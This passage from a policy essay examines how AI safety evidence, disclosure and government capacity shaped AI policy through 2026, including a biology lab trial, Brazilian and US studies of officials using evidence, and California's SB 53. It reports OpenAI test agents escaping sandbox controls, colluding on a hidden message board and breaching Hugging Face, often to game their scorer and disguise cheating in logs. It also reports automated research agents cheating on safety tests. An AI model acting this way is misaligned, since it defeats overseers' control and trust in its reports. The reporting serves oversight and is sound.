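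Waiting 90 days to disclose a flaw is safe only if attackers are unlikely to find it in the meantime, and capable AI models make flaws cheaper and quicker to find. But a shorter deadline would push more work onto maintainers who are already asking for fewer reports.

The method also requires that the weakness can be patched. A developer can repair the safeguards of a model it runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall a model that people have downloaded, and Bernardi and colleagues note that a small team can cheaply strip the safeguards from such a model. The problem is worse in biology. If someone published a way to make a virus more dangerous, no vaccine would be ready in 90 days, and the instructions would remain useful to an attacker indefinitely. Biologists therefore have to decide whether to publish at all.

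### What 153 novices did in a laboratory

One biology experiment that went through such a review tested whether AI helps beginners with the kind of laboratory work needed to build a virus. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people around Boston with little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Participants spent eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five tasks, with harmless materials and no human guidance. An advisory board that included biosecurity and national security experts considered the risks of publishing the results before authorising their release.

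The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

This null result is weak evidence that AI made no difference, because few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the usual sample-size formula, a trial with a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would need about 350 people in each group, making it more than four times the size of this one.

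On other measures, AI seemed to help a little. In the AI group, 69% of people grew cells, compared with 55% in the other group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps staff monitored. In an analysis added afterwards, Hong and colleagues estimated that people with AI were 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI hindered them, to 2.6.

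AISI's own research, which sounds more alarming, found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. The two findings are compatible, since writing a plan and carrying it out by hand are different skills. Both groups in the Boston trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching.

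The trial would not justify a developer relaxing its filters on biology questions in late 2026, even though it gives good reason to doubt that a high score on a written biology test translates into success in the laboratory. The newest model in the trial came out in August 2025, the participants had four hours of training in using AI, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case. A determined group would have more time and probably more skill than the participants.

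In this case, work on the defence got no further than measurement. Six months passed between the last laboratory session and publication, and developers often replace their models in less time than that. The trial's method may therefore stay useful longer than its results. Researchers could repeat the trial with newer models and count the steps that participants complete, which provides more information than counting only the few who finish.

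### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with weaker safeguards than it uses for the public. Controls in the tests were supposed to keep the models off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around those controls, communicated with each other without permission and broke into Hugging Face.

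An internal OpenAI team had detected the problem in late May, when it saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know how serious the May discovery was. Their staff repaired the affected system and restarted the tests, and the agents broke into Hugging Face within days. OpenAI learned that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

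OpenAI also had software that checked models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, which it used during much of its training but not during these tests. The company estimates that the version in use in August, which it had improved with hindsight, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Even so, the problem was less a lack of technical knowledge than a failure to pass on a warning and to use the software during these tests.

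OpenAI brought in two employees from METR and one from Redwood Research, both outside organisations, to work at its offices for a total of six days. They published their findings as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), and Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, summarised them under the same title. They used about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning to establish that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and 700 had joined the attack.

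They also studied why the agents joined. The most common reason was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Agents also tried to disguise their cheating in the records, although the investigators rarely saw signs that the agents meant to deceive people. Better security might stop an agent that cheats, but a developer that knows the motive can also change the training and tests that make cheating attractive. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board had never been solved by any of its models. It is now training models to stop or ask for help when a task seems impossible.

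OpenAI now also requires its reasoning monitor for all training and testing in which its more capable models can use tools. The most serious alerts summon staff, who should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company isolated its test systems more strictly, wrote clearer rules on who must respond to a warning and who can stop a run, and paused some training while it made the repairs.

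The published evidence that these changes work comes from OpenAI. In a test the company built after the breach, models were over 100 times less likely to compromise its systems when they ran with the instructions and controls that ChatGPT uses. METR and Redwood could not assess the repairs because their agreement with OpenAI covered only the agents' behaviour, mainly between 7 and 13 July. It excluded the safeguards, the extent of the damage and the planned remedies, and the missed warnings in May fell outside those dates. OpenAI did not pay the investigators, but it decided what they could investigate.

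### Who produced the information

None of the three cases shows a disclosure law producing the information that the public received.

| Case | Public money | Legal duty | Developers' own interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking tests and restricted release | Paid for AISI's tests | No visible part | Anthropic gave AISI access and published its own results |
| Laboratory trial | Not among the listed funders | No visible part | The industry's safety association helped to pay, and companies advised on the design |
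| Hugging Face breach | No visible part | No visible part | OpenAI invited investigators after the victim had announced the attack |

These cases are a limited test of what a transparency duty can achieve, because the laws are new and regulators may have received confidential reports. They do show how much disclosure depended on companies seeing an advantage in openness. Anthropic could present itself as capable and careful, and Schneier calls Glasswing a "fantastic PR move". OpenAI had less choice, because Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, five days before OpenAI admitted its part. Hugging Face then published its own post-mortem, which Fortune (2026) used to describe what the agents had been looking for.

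If a developer's agents escape without harming an outsider, there may be nobody to force the developer to act. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's own investigation. A law could require these logs, but current state definitions of an incident would not be enough because they leave out most near misses.

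Donors' contribution is easy to overlook. Two foundations helped to pay for the laboratory trial, and Redwood runs partly on grants.

### Why a good finding goes unused

Bernardi and colleagues point out that societies took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood. They blame such delays on a lack of shared understanding, weak institutions and poor coordination between countries. The 2026 cases suggest more specific causes.

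It may be nobody's job to act on a finding. The team that saw OpenAI's agents misbehave in May did not control the tests in July, and a volunteer who maintains a piece of software may have a full-time job elsewhere. Telling more people does not solve this, because each can assume that someone else will act. OpenAI's new rules on who must respond are a sensible fix, as long as the named people have the authority to stop expensive work.

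Sometimes the owner exists but has little reason to pay, as when thousands of companies rely on the same open-source program. Public money could do more good here by paying maintainers than by funding the search for more flaws. Anthropic is supporting an Open Source Security Foundation project that helps maintainers handle flaw reports. Two US government research agencies had already funded a competition for AI tools that protect important software before attackers were widely using similar tools.

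A finding can also go out of date. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate it would grow almost sixfold in a year, so a safeguard based on last year's test might face a very different model. AISI warns that the trend is not a forecast, but Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both exceeded it. Some defences stay useful for longer. After testing Mythos Preview, AISI advised businesses to install updates, control who has access and keep good records, which helps against human attackers and future models too.

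### AI that works on its own safeguards

AI may make research findings go out of date faster, but it may also speed up the search for remedies. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this on ten known faults in AI models, including deception, flattery and being tricked into answering harmful requests. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research and proposed a way to retrain a small model. It then trained the model for about half an hour, checked its scores on several safety tests and tried to improve them.

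To guard against misleading gains, Chen and colleagues did not let the agents see the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model. A method failed if it made the small model clearly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. The researchers also kept one safety test hidden from the agents throughout. For all ten faults, training with the leading method improved the small model's score on that test. Selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

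The agents also did better than people, though under more favourable conditions. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers proposed ideas for seven of the faults, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the researchers could not see their results and try again, while the agents' best method was selected from about 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct comparison.

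The agents' cost may matter more than the result of the contest. Each agent costs about $4 an hour in model charges, so running five for 48 hours costs about $960, excluding the cost of computers for training. One researcher paid $150 an hour costs $1,200 for eight hours.

These agents speed up the design of remedies, but only for faults that people can already measure. Chen and colleagues say they chose such faults because success was easy to score, and cite the MASK honesty test as an example of the public benchmarks that make this possible. Funding a good safety test may therefore now help in two ways, by revealing a fault and by giving automated researchers a target. There is no comparable score for whether people can supervise a system more capable than themselves.

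Chen and colleagues found that the agents cheated in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, and excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance, and others hid a step that broke the rules. Another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the code before each training run, but it might share the agents' blind spots. Where no reliable test exists, a person would have to judge the agents' work, and might be easier to fool.

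Faster design also doesn't speed up the later steps. Mythos Preview found software flaws so quickly that repairs became the bottleneck, and automated safety research could similarly produce more remedies than developers have time to check. Adoption should be easier when the company that runs the agents also owns the model. In an early trial, Chen and colleagues used an automated researcher to retrain an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. With only about 2,400 training examples, the retrained model came close to the released model's scores on the ten faults. A rival developer would have to decide for itself whether the method was worth using.

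## Whether officials and legislators act on evidence

Officials, like rival developers, have to decide whether to act on someone else's finding. They may never see it, may misread it, or may believe it and still do nothing. Economists have tested each possibility by giving research to some officials and not others, or by checking what governments did with the results of their own trials. Most of these studies concern ordinary programmes such as tax collection and schooling.

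### Mayors who heard about reminder letters

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments with officials from 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In the larger one, held at a training convention for newly elected mayors in 2016, the researchers invited 881 of 1,818 mayors, chosen at random, to an optional 45-minute session on collecting more tax. An instructor described trials in which reminder letters had led more people to pay, showed the mayors a sample letter and handed out a printed summary.

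Interviewers who did not know which mayors had received invitations telephoned the town halls 15 to 24 months later. About 32% of towns in the comparison group were using reminders. Attending the session raised a town's likelihood of using them by 10.3 percentage points.

Only 38% of the invited mayors came, and they may have been more open to new ideas than the rest. Hjort and colleagues therefore compared all the invited mayors with those who weren't invited, then scaled up the difference to account for the invited mayors who stayed away. Being invited raised the use of reminders by only about four percentage points. The estimated effect of attending is imprecise, plausibly anywhere from roughly zero to 21 points.

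Tax officials gave much the same answers as mayors, which makes it less likely that mayors were exaggerating to please the researchers. But some mayors may simply have learned that reminder letters exist, and a recommendation without any research might have worked as well. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities. They could not measure whether the towns collected more tax.

The smaller experiment tested whether officials want research. Hjort and colleagues gave 764 officials, most of them mayors, tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States. The officials could trade tickets for the results of a study on programmes for young children, and on average they gave up tickets worth about $36. Most then moved their estimates towards the study's result, but about a quarter did not change theirs.

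### Cities that ran their own trials

American cities often failed to use ideas they had tested on their own residents. DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, followed up 73 trials that 30 cities ran between 2015 and 2019 with the Behavioural Insights Team, which applies psychology to public services. Each trial tested a new or reworded message, such as a simpler letter about unpaid traffic fines. On average, the better wording raised the share of people who did what the city wanted from 15% to about 17%.

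When DellaVigna and colleagues contacted the city departments, starting in March 2021, they found that cities had kept the new wording after only 20 of the 73 trials (27%), even though the changes were cheap and city staff had helped design them.

| Comparison between trials | Share adopted |
|---|---|
| City already sent the message / trial created it | 67% / 12% |
| Largest third of effects / smallest third | 38% / 17% |
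| City's contact person still employed there / had left | 33% / 19% |
| Larger cities / smaller cities | 32% / 22% |
| Statistically significant benefit / negative result | 30% / 25% |

The only strong predictor of adoption was whether a trial changed an existing message or introduced a new one. Cities' adoption rate was 55 percentage points higher for existing messages, while the researchers and practitioners whom DellaVigna and colleagues asked to forecast the results had expected a gap of 11 points. The cost of paper and postage does not explain the gap, because it was similar for online messages. When cities did not adopt a new message after its trial, they sent no message at all.

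DellaVigna and colleagues blame organisational inertia. A department that posts a tax notice every year already has the staff and budget for it, so changing the words is easy, but nobody has the job of sending a letter that existed only for a trial. Evidence seemed to matter more where a message already existed. Cities adopted the new wording after 90% of trials with a statistically significant benefit and 45% of the others, though this comparison rests on only 21 trials.

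In a follow-up survey, city officials said leaders making adoption a priority would help most. They rated reminders and stronger evidence as the least helpful of seven options. DellaVigna and colleagues estimate that the cities gained only a third of the improvement they could have had by adopting every version that worked.

### A ready-made letter and an office's routines

A short talk changed policy in Brazil, while American departments dropped improvements they had tested themselves, but the two studies measured different things. Hjort and colleagues measured how much the talk increased the use of reminders, and most towns would not have used them even after the talk. DellaVigna and colleagues measured how often departments kept an idea after testing it.

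The information also reached different people. The Brazilian mayors were about to begin four-year terms, could order a change and received a sample letter. In the American cities, the person who knew most about a trial was often an employee in one department, who might have left by the time anyone asked about adoption.

DellaVigna and colleagues reanalysed the Brazilian data to see whether existing routines mattered there too. In one model, the session led about 42% of towns that already sent a letter to include all three recommended features: the deadline, the threat of a fine or audit, and a line saying that most people pay on time. The rate for other changes, such as starting to send a letter, was about 3%. The 42% estimate has a wide margin of error, and a model in which some towns adopted the whole template at once fits the data about as well.

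If routines matter this much, disclosure laws can help officials act on new research, whatever developers disclose. An office that collects a risk summary every three months could add a question when researchers discover a new danger. Officials would find it harder to use the same finding if they first had to set up a testing programme. But old questions also persist in a routine, so somebody has to be responsible for removing those that no longer matter.

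### How officials read a result

An official who wants to use research can still give it too much or too little weight. In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) studied this among government officials, aid agency staff, and researchers, mainly at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops. Each participant estimated a development programme's effect by assigning probabilities to a range of possible results. Vivalt and Coville then showed participants new findings, randomly varying the size of the effect and the uncertainty around it, and asked them to estimate again.

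They compared the answers with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief. In the simplest version, the weight a study should get is the variance of the person's prior estimate divided by the sum of that variance and the study's. Suppose an official expects a programme to raise test scores by 2 points, with a standard deviation of 2, and a study finds a rise of 6. If the study's standard error is 1, its weight is 4/(4 + 1), or 80%, and the official should revise the estimate to 5.2 points. If the standard error is 4, the weight falls to 4/(4 + 16), or 20%, and the revised estimate should be only 2.8.

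Vivalt and Coville found that people did not distinguish enough between precise and imprecise results, and that they changed their estimates more when a result was better than expected than when it was worse. Together, these biases could lead people to expect an effect almost 10% larger than Bayes' rule would justify, and to be too confident about it. The range in which they were 95% sure the true effect lay was 31% too narrow.

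Government officials began with higher expectations of the programmes than researchers did and were more certain of them, although they knew less about the programmes. But the two groups did not differ significantly in how they responded to new evidence, so hiring researchers would not necessarily remove the biases in those responses. People took more account of a study's precision when Vivalt and Coville gave them its sample size instead of its margin of error.

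Hjort and colleagues found no sign that the Brazilian officials favoured good news, but they too found that officials paid too little attention to precision. One of the studies of young children they used, from Colombia, had almost 11 times as many participants as another from Jamaica. Under a simple version of Bayes' rule, officials should have given the Colombian study about 11 times as much weight, relative to their earlier opinions, as the Jamaican one. They gave it 1.8 times as much.

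Officials could easily misread the Boston trial of novices in a biology laboratory in this way. An official who remembered that people with AI did no better, but forgot that few people in either group succeeded, would be far too reassured.

Officials may also pay too little attention to how much good a programme does. In Toma and Bell's (2022) study, *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers’ Sensitivity to Program Impact*, US officials put a monetary value on hypothetical government programmes that differed in how many people they reached, what kind of outcome they affected and how long the benefits lasted. According to the Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Understanding and improving how policymakers respond to program impact*, 192 employees of 22 federal agencies took part.

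Toma and Bell found that officials valued a programme with 10% more impact only about 3.3% more, rather than the 10% that would be proportional. At that rate, an official would pay only about a quarter more for a programme that did twice as much good. Members of the public were even less sensitive to impact, at 2.1%, according to the World Bank's *How sensitive are policymakers to impact?*. Officials who reported more experience with evaluation were no more sensitive than their colleagues.

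Toma and Bell then tried showing two programmes side by side, and combining each programme's features into a single measure of impact. These aids raised the officials' figure from 3.3% to about 5.3%. According to the US General Services Administration, only 13% of the officials contacted took part, and those who did risked no public money. Even so, a side-by-side comparison is easy to try. A budget officer could use one to compare a grant for testing AI models with a grant for repairing open-source software, if someone could estimate what each would achieve.

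### Training officials to use evidence

Training had a larger effect in Pakistan. For *Training Policymakers in Econometrics*, Mehmood, Naseer and Chen (2021) worked with the academy that prepares recruits for the elite civil service. They call their roughly 200 participants "deputy ministers", but these were new recruits from a single year. A lottery weighted by each recruit's preference gave some a textbook on separating cause from coincidence and the others a self-help book. The recruits wrote two essays on their book, watched a lecture by its author and discussed how to apply it at work.

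About six months after receiving the books, the recruits chose between paying for computer laboratories in schools and treating pupils for intestinal worms. Mehmood and colleagues suggested the computers to the recruits, then showed them a summary of a long-running trial in which children treated for worms later earned 13% more per hour. Among recruits with the econometrics training, the share choosing worm treatment rose from 40% to 80%. The other group did not show this shift after seeing the summary.

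The recruits' choice was hypothetical, although officials of similar rank faced the same choice at the time. Economists still disagree about how much deworming raises earnings decades later, so choosing it shows that the recruits trusted the trial, not necessarily that they picked the better policy. The course counted towards their qualification, so they had more reason to study than a busy legislator does.

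It is also doubtful whether such training would help with AI risk. The trained recruits would pay more for a randomised trial and about half as much for a study that only showed a correlation. That preference is sensible when a trial is possible, but nobody can run one on the theft of a model's weights or an AI system's escape from human control. Officials with this training might dismiss incident reports and safety tests, which are often the best evidence available.

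The same economists later randomly assigned senior Pakistani officials to workshops on AI (Mehmood, Naseer and Chen 2024, *AI Education as State Capacity*). The workshops changed the officials' attitudes to adopting AI and how much money they allocated to digital services. Exposure to activism about AI fairness, also randomly assigned, reduced both their willingness to adopt AI and the funding. The experiment concerned governments using AI, not regulating its developers, but it suggests that what officials do depends partly on who briefs them. If AI companies provide most of the training, officials may become more knowledgeable without becoming more independent.

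### Congress's own technology office

Legislators have less time than civil service recruits to learn how to judge a study, and they make decisions on far more subjects. The US Congress once dealt with this by employing its own experts in the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972. A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the two parties, supervised the office. Committees asked for studies, staff consulted panels of specialists and interested groups, and the reports set out what each policy option would involve without recommending one.

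In its last full year the office had about 140 permanent staff and cost about $22 million. That budget is more than $45 million in today's money, or roughly half what Britain spends each year on its AI Security Institute. The office had produced about 750 reports by the time Congress closed it in 1995.

One of the clearest cases of influence is a 1979 study in which the office calculated that vaccinating older people against pneumonia would be good value. At the time, the law did not allow Medicare to pay for the vaccine. Congress changed the law the following year. The study addressed the question legislators had to decide, but nobody knows how they would have voted without it.

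It is harder to tell how much the office influenced the law on lie detectors. In 1983 it reported little evidence that the tests worked for screening employees, and five years later Congress banned most private employers from using them for that purpose. The ban closely fits the finding, but trade unions and civil liberties groups had also campaigned against the tests for years.

Supporters also credited the office with saving $368 million by criticising a plan to buy computers for the Social Security Administration, enough to pay for the office at its final budget for more than 16 years. They said its warnings helped end the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, an expensive federal effort to replace imported oil. But oil prices were falling by then, and President Reagan's administration opposed the corporation anyway.

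These cases come mostly from the office's supporters, who had reason to remember its successes, and they represent a tiny fraction of its 750 reports. There was also no similar Congress without such an office for comparison. The record makes it plausible that the office sometimes changed a law or saved more than it cost, but it doesn't show how often.

In 1984 the physicist Ashton Carter, later the US defence secretary, wrote a paper for the office on Reagan's plan to shoot down nuclear missiles from space. He concluded that the chance of a near-perfect defence was too remote to base national policy on. The Pentagon demanded that the office withdraw the paper. The office had outside experts review it and stood by it, but Congress went on giving the programme billions of dollars.

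The political scientist Bruce Bimber argues in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996) that the Office of Technology Assessment became neutral because it had to serve committees led by both parties. Neutrality earned it respect but few strong defenders, which made it easy to cut when Republicans won control of Congress in 1994 after promising to reduce Congress's own spending. Critics also complained that its reports often took more than a year, too long to inform many bills, and some conservatives still resented its work on missile defence. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, now carries out some technology assessments.

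### Evidence and party

The parties also differ in how often they cite science. Alexander Furnas, Timothy LaPira and Dashun Wang (2025), in *Partisan Disparities in the Use of Science in Policy*, linked hundreds of thousands of documents from congressional committees and think tanks to the scientific papers they cited. Documents from Democratic-controlled committees were about 1.8 times as likely to cite science as those from Republican-controlled ones. Left-leaning think tanks were about five times as likely to cite science as right-leaning ones. The two sides mostly cited different papers.

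The gap persisted across policy subjects and over time, so it does not just reflect the topics each party prefers. Furnas and colleagues also surveyed more than 3,000 people in politics and policymaking and found that Republicans trusted scientists much less than Democrats did, which may explain part of the gap. But citations are an imperfect measure of influence, because a committee can cite a study to justify a decision it has already made, or rely on a scientist's advice without citing anything.

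Martin Baekgaard, Julian Christensen and colleagues (2019), in *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, asked 954 Danish politicians to interpret figures on the performance of public services. The politicians were more likely to misread the figures when the correct answer conflicted with their views on public and private provision. Additional evidence made them rely more on their existing views, although the researchers had expected it to correct the misreadings.

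AI has not yet divided American legislators clearly along party lines. In 2025 the Senate almost unanimously rejected a measure that would have discouraged state AI laws. That vote was about the powers of the states as well as the risks of AI, and agreement could weaken once a party becomes identified with a particular policy.

Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff ran an experiment on AI policy, reported in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), in which they worked with a think tank to email more than 7,000 US state legislators. Some emails told a story about AI, some gave expert information, and others only described the think tank. The stories and the expert information attracted about equal interest, and both attracted more than the description of the think tank. Schiff and Schiff measured responses such as clicks on links, which show that an office paid attention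 but not that a legislator changed a vote.

### From reminder letters to AI risk

Briefing officials on limiting what AI companies may do would probably have smaller effects than the experiments with mayors and city departments found, because those experiments did not include a well-funded opponent telling officials that the evidence was wrong. A Brazilian mayor who sent reminder letters could expect more revenue at little cost, and no powerful group had reason to object. A governor who delayed the release of a frontier model would impose a large cost on a company that could hire lobbyists, commission its own research and go to court.

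The AI evidence would also be weaker. The mayors heard that reminder letters had raised tax compliance by about 12% across several trials. An official reading about loss of control would find tests on models that may already be out of date, a few incidents, and experts who disagree about the probability of disaster. The optimism that Vivalt and Coville found could lead officials to accept reassuring results too readily, while their neglect of uncertainty could lead them to give too much weight to any result, reassuring or alarming.

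In another respect, AI may have an advantage over reminder letters. American city officials said they most needed their leaders' interest, and few leaders care much about the wording of a letter about traffic fines. An attack by runaway AI agents can get a governor's attention within days. Research completed beforehand could then matter a great deal, even if officials ignored it at first, as long as someone in the office still knew where to find it.

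Researchers could test whether legislators act on evidence by briefing a randomly chosen group on AI safety tests, giving half of them a developer's rebuttal as well, and recording which amendments each half proposed and how its members voted. Comparing the two halves would show how much of the briefing's effect remains after a rebuttal. Legislators talk to one another, so the experiment would work better across many state legislatures than within one.

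## What capacity has changed in AI policy so far

The best available evidence is the record of government decisions since 2023, because nobody has yet run an experiment that follows AI safety evidence through to a legislator's vote. For each decision, the test is whether officials would have done the same thing without the research, disclosures or expert body they had.

Political scientists try to answer such questions by process tracing. They divide an explanation into steps and work out what evidence each step should have left, such as a dated draft or a witness's account. They then look for that evidence, and for what a rival explanation would have left. Some evidence can rule an explanation out. For example, a report that reached officials after a decision cannot have caused it. Other evidence, such as a minister's private note that a test result changed her mind, strongly supports an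 explanation, but its absence proves little.

A trace is stronger evidence for an explanation when it would be unlikely if the explanation were wrong. Suppose a historian thinks there is a 50% chance that an expert report shaped a law, and then learns that the law's sponsor credits the report. Sponsors like to credit experts, so this might happen 90% of the time if the report mattered and 60% of the time if it did not. The historian's estimate should rise only to 60%. If the law instead contained a provision that nobody had proposed before the report, that would be much stronger evidence. If this happened in 50% of cases where a report mattered and 5% of cases where it did not, the estimate should rise from 50% to about 91%.

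Proof that something influenced policy does not show that it made policy better. A new rule is an improvement only if it prevents more harm than it causes. The number of new laws is therefore a poor measure of improvement, since a government that studies good evidence and decides not to regulate may have made the better choice.

### California from the veto to SB 53

SB 1047, a California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required the largest AI developers to assess whether their models could cause mass deaths or cripple infrastructure, undergo annual outside audits, and have a way to shut their models down. Both houses of the legislature passed it. Eight of the state's members of Congress urged Governor Gavin Newsom to stop it and called the concerns behind it "hypothetical", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

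Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, but wrote that any California-only approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science" (quoted in Stein and Harris, 2025, *California Governor's Report Sidesteps AI Liability*). He then set up the expert working group that recommended "trust but verify".

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist and one of the group's three leaders, had prominently opposed SB 1047. The group's report, published on 17 June 2025, nevertheless warned that the chance to govern AI effectively might not last. TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’* lists some of the report's new evidence. Anthropic had said that its Claude 4 models might be able to help terrorists make biological weapons, and OpenAI's o3 had reportedly outperformed 94% of virologists on an important test. No American law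 then required developers to publish such results, so this evidence came from outside research and voluntary disclosure.

Three weeks later Wiener expanded SB 53 into a disclosure law. Until then the bill had dealt mainly with whistleblowers and public computing. In *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, he said the new provisions drew on the working group's recommendations. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto.

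This is the best evidence so far that expert work changed an AI law. The dates fit, the sponsor credits the report, and the bill asks for what the report recommended. But political bargaining would have produced much of the same evidence. After a veto, Wiener needed a bill that Newsom would sign, and a disclosure law was an obvious weaker alternative. He told KQED, in *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, that he had worked very hard with the governor to produce the bill.

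Industry pressure also helped shape the result. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of SB 53 to lobbying. Technology companies spent millions of dollars on lobbying that year and threatened to leave the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California backs down on AI laws* (2025). California would probably have passed some narrower law without the working group. The group's report probably affected which disclosures the law required and made it easier for Newsom to sign, because a known critic of SB 1047 had helped write the report.

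The working group may also have slowed AI policy. Stein and Harris compare it to the tactics of tobacco and fossil fuel companies, which called for more study to delay regulation. They complain that the report appeared more than halfway through the legislative year and contained nothing substantial about liability, so legislators had no guidance on when AI companies should pay for harm. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have sped up state AI policy by about two years.

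### An attack that fell below the reporting threshold

SB 53 had been in force for six months when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. At a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow of Cal OES, the emergency office that receives incident reports, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

SB 53's only clause on near misses covers models that deceive their developers, except in tests designed to produce that behaviour. KQED reads this exception as covering OpenAI's test. The exception arguably does not apply, because OpenAI designed the test to produce hacking, not the deception by some agents, which faked parts of their own activity logs. Even if it does not, OpenAI could have judged that the deception did not materially increase catastrophic risk.

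A Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 is not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. That is reasonable for an office with few staff to read the reports. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "no secret" that no company's models had reached the law's thresholds when it passed. Legislators had written the law for future disasters, and it did not cover the near misses that came first.

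Other incidents in 2026 also fell outside the law. Mission Local lists break-ins by Anthropic's and Meta's systems. It also lists OpenAI's agents' hijacking of a German website in May, which became public only when Reuters reported it in September. The Attorney General's complaint alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported only 27 of the more than 80 losses of control it admitted to investigators, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

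*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, traces how the public found out about the recent incidents. The information came from independent researchers, AI companies, companies that the agents had breached, and government evaluators. The paper does not credit any incident-reporting law with revealing an incident.

New York and Illinois had the same gap as California because they use the same definition of a critical safety incident. The governor of Illinois signed that state's law ten days before Hugging Face announced the attack. Politico's *Newsom floats prospect of special session or executive action on AI* (2026) rightly treats the spread of such laws as proof of California's influence, but the other states copied a threshold that no real incident had yet tested.

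Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack. The bill's text supports him, because a reportable incident could include a model acting autonomously without a user's request, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. OpenAI could still have disputed whether the attack demonstrably increased that risk. It is harder to say whether the vetoed bill would have prevented the attack, since an annual audit might have missed a fault that appeared in late May.

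### What led to the November recommendations

OpenAI was among the first to propose a change. In August it asked California to require developers to monitor models in training and testing for conduct that could breach another organisation's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It also wanted stronger security throughout development. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 two years earlier.

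In September Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, the bills on outside verification that had failed the year before. On 18 September he ordered state agencies to recommend further changes within two months. According to CalMatters, he asked for ways to place outside evaluators in AI companies, verify the companies' safety frameworks, require a "kill switch" and widen incident reporting.

The resulting recommendations, which the Governor of California released on 18 November, would replace much of SB 53's reliance on developers' own rules. The state would set minimum standards for safety, security and transparency, and licensed auditors would test models throughout training, development and use. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists the main details:

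- Developers would have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident, instead of 15 days, and would have to report more kinds of incident.
- State officials might assign auditors to companies, and could revoke the licence of an auditor that lacked independence or skill.
- Protection for whistleblowers would extend to contractors and former employees.
- Developers would disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, and the state could limit the use of AI to design AI.

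Newsom told Politico, "After that Hugging Face incident weeks ago, we were on this." He also blamed the Trump administration for doing nothing, a contrast he had reason to draw as a likely presidential candidate. By then more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had signed a letter calling for a slowdown, and an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a public warning that AI could kill everyone.

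This sequence began when Hugging Face itself announced the attack, and the developers' compulsory disclosures played no visible part in it. The Attorney General's lawsuit relied on public reports and on information his office had demanded. Grande (2026), in *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*, reported the subpoena on 1 October, six weeks before the Attorney General sued. OpenAI disclosed more in response to his office's demands than it had under its duty to report.

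SB 53 did contribute in another way, by defining a reportable incident. Legislators could ask an official in public whether the attack met the definition, and his answer exposed a specific fault that they could correct. The frameworks published under the law also gave the agencies something for outsiders to verify. Newsom's office told Mission Local that the law was designed to be updated. SB 53 provides for this through an annual review of its main definitions by the state's technology department, but the reviews do not begin until 2027, and the attack raised the question of an update before then.

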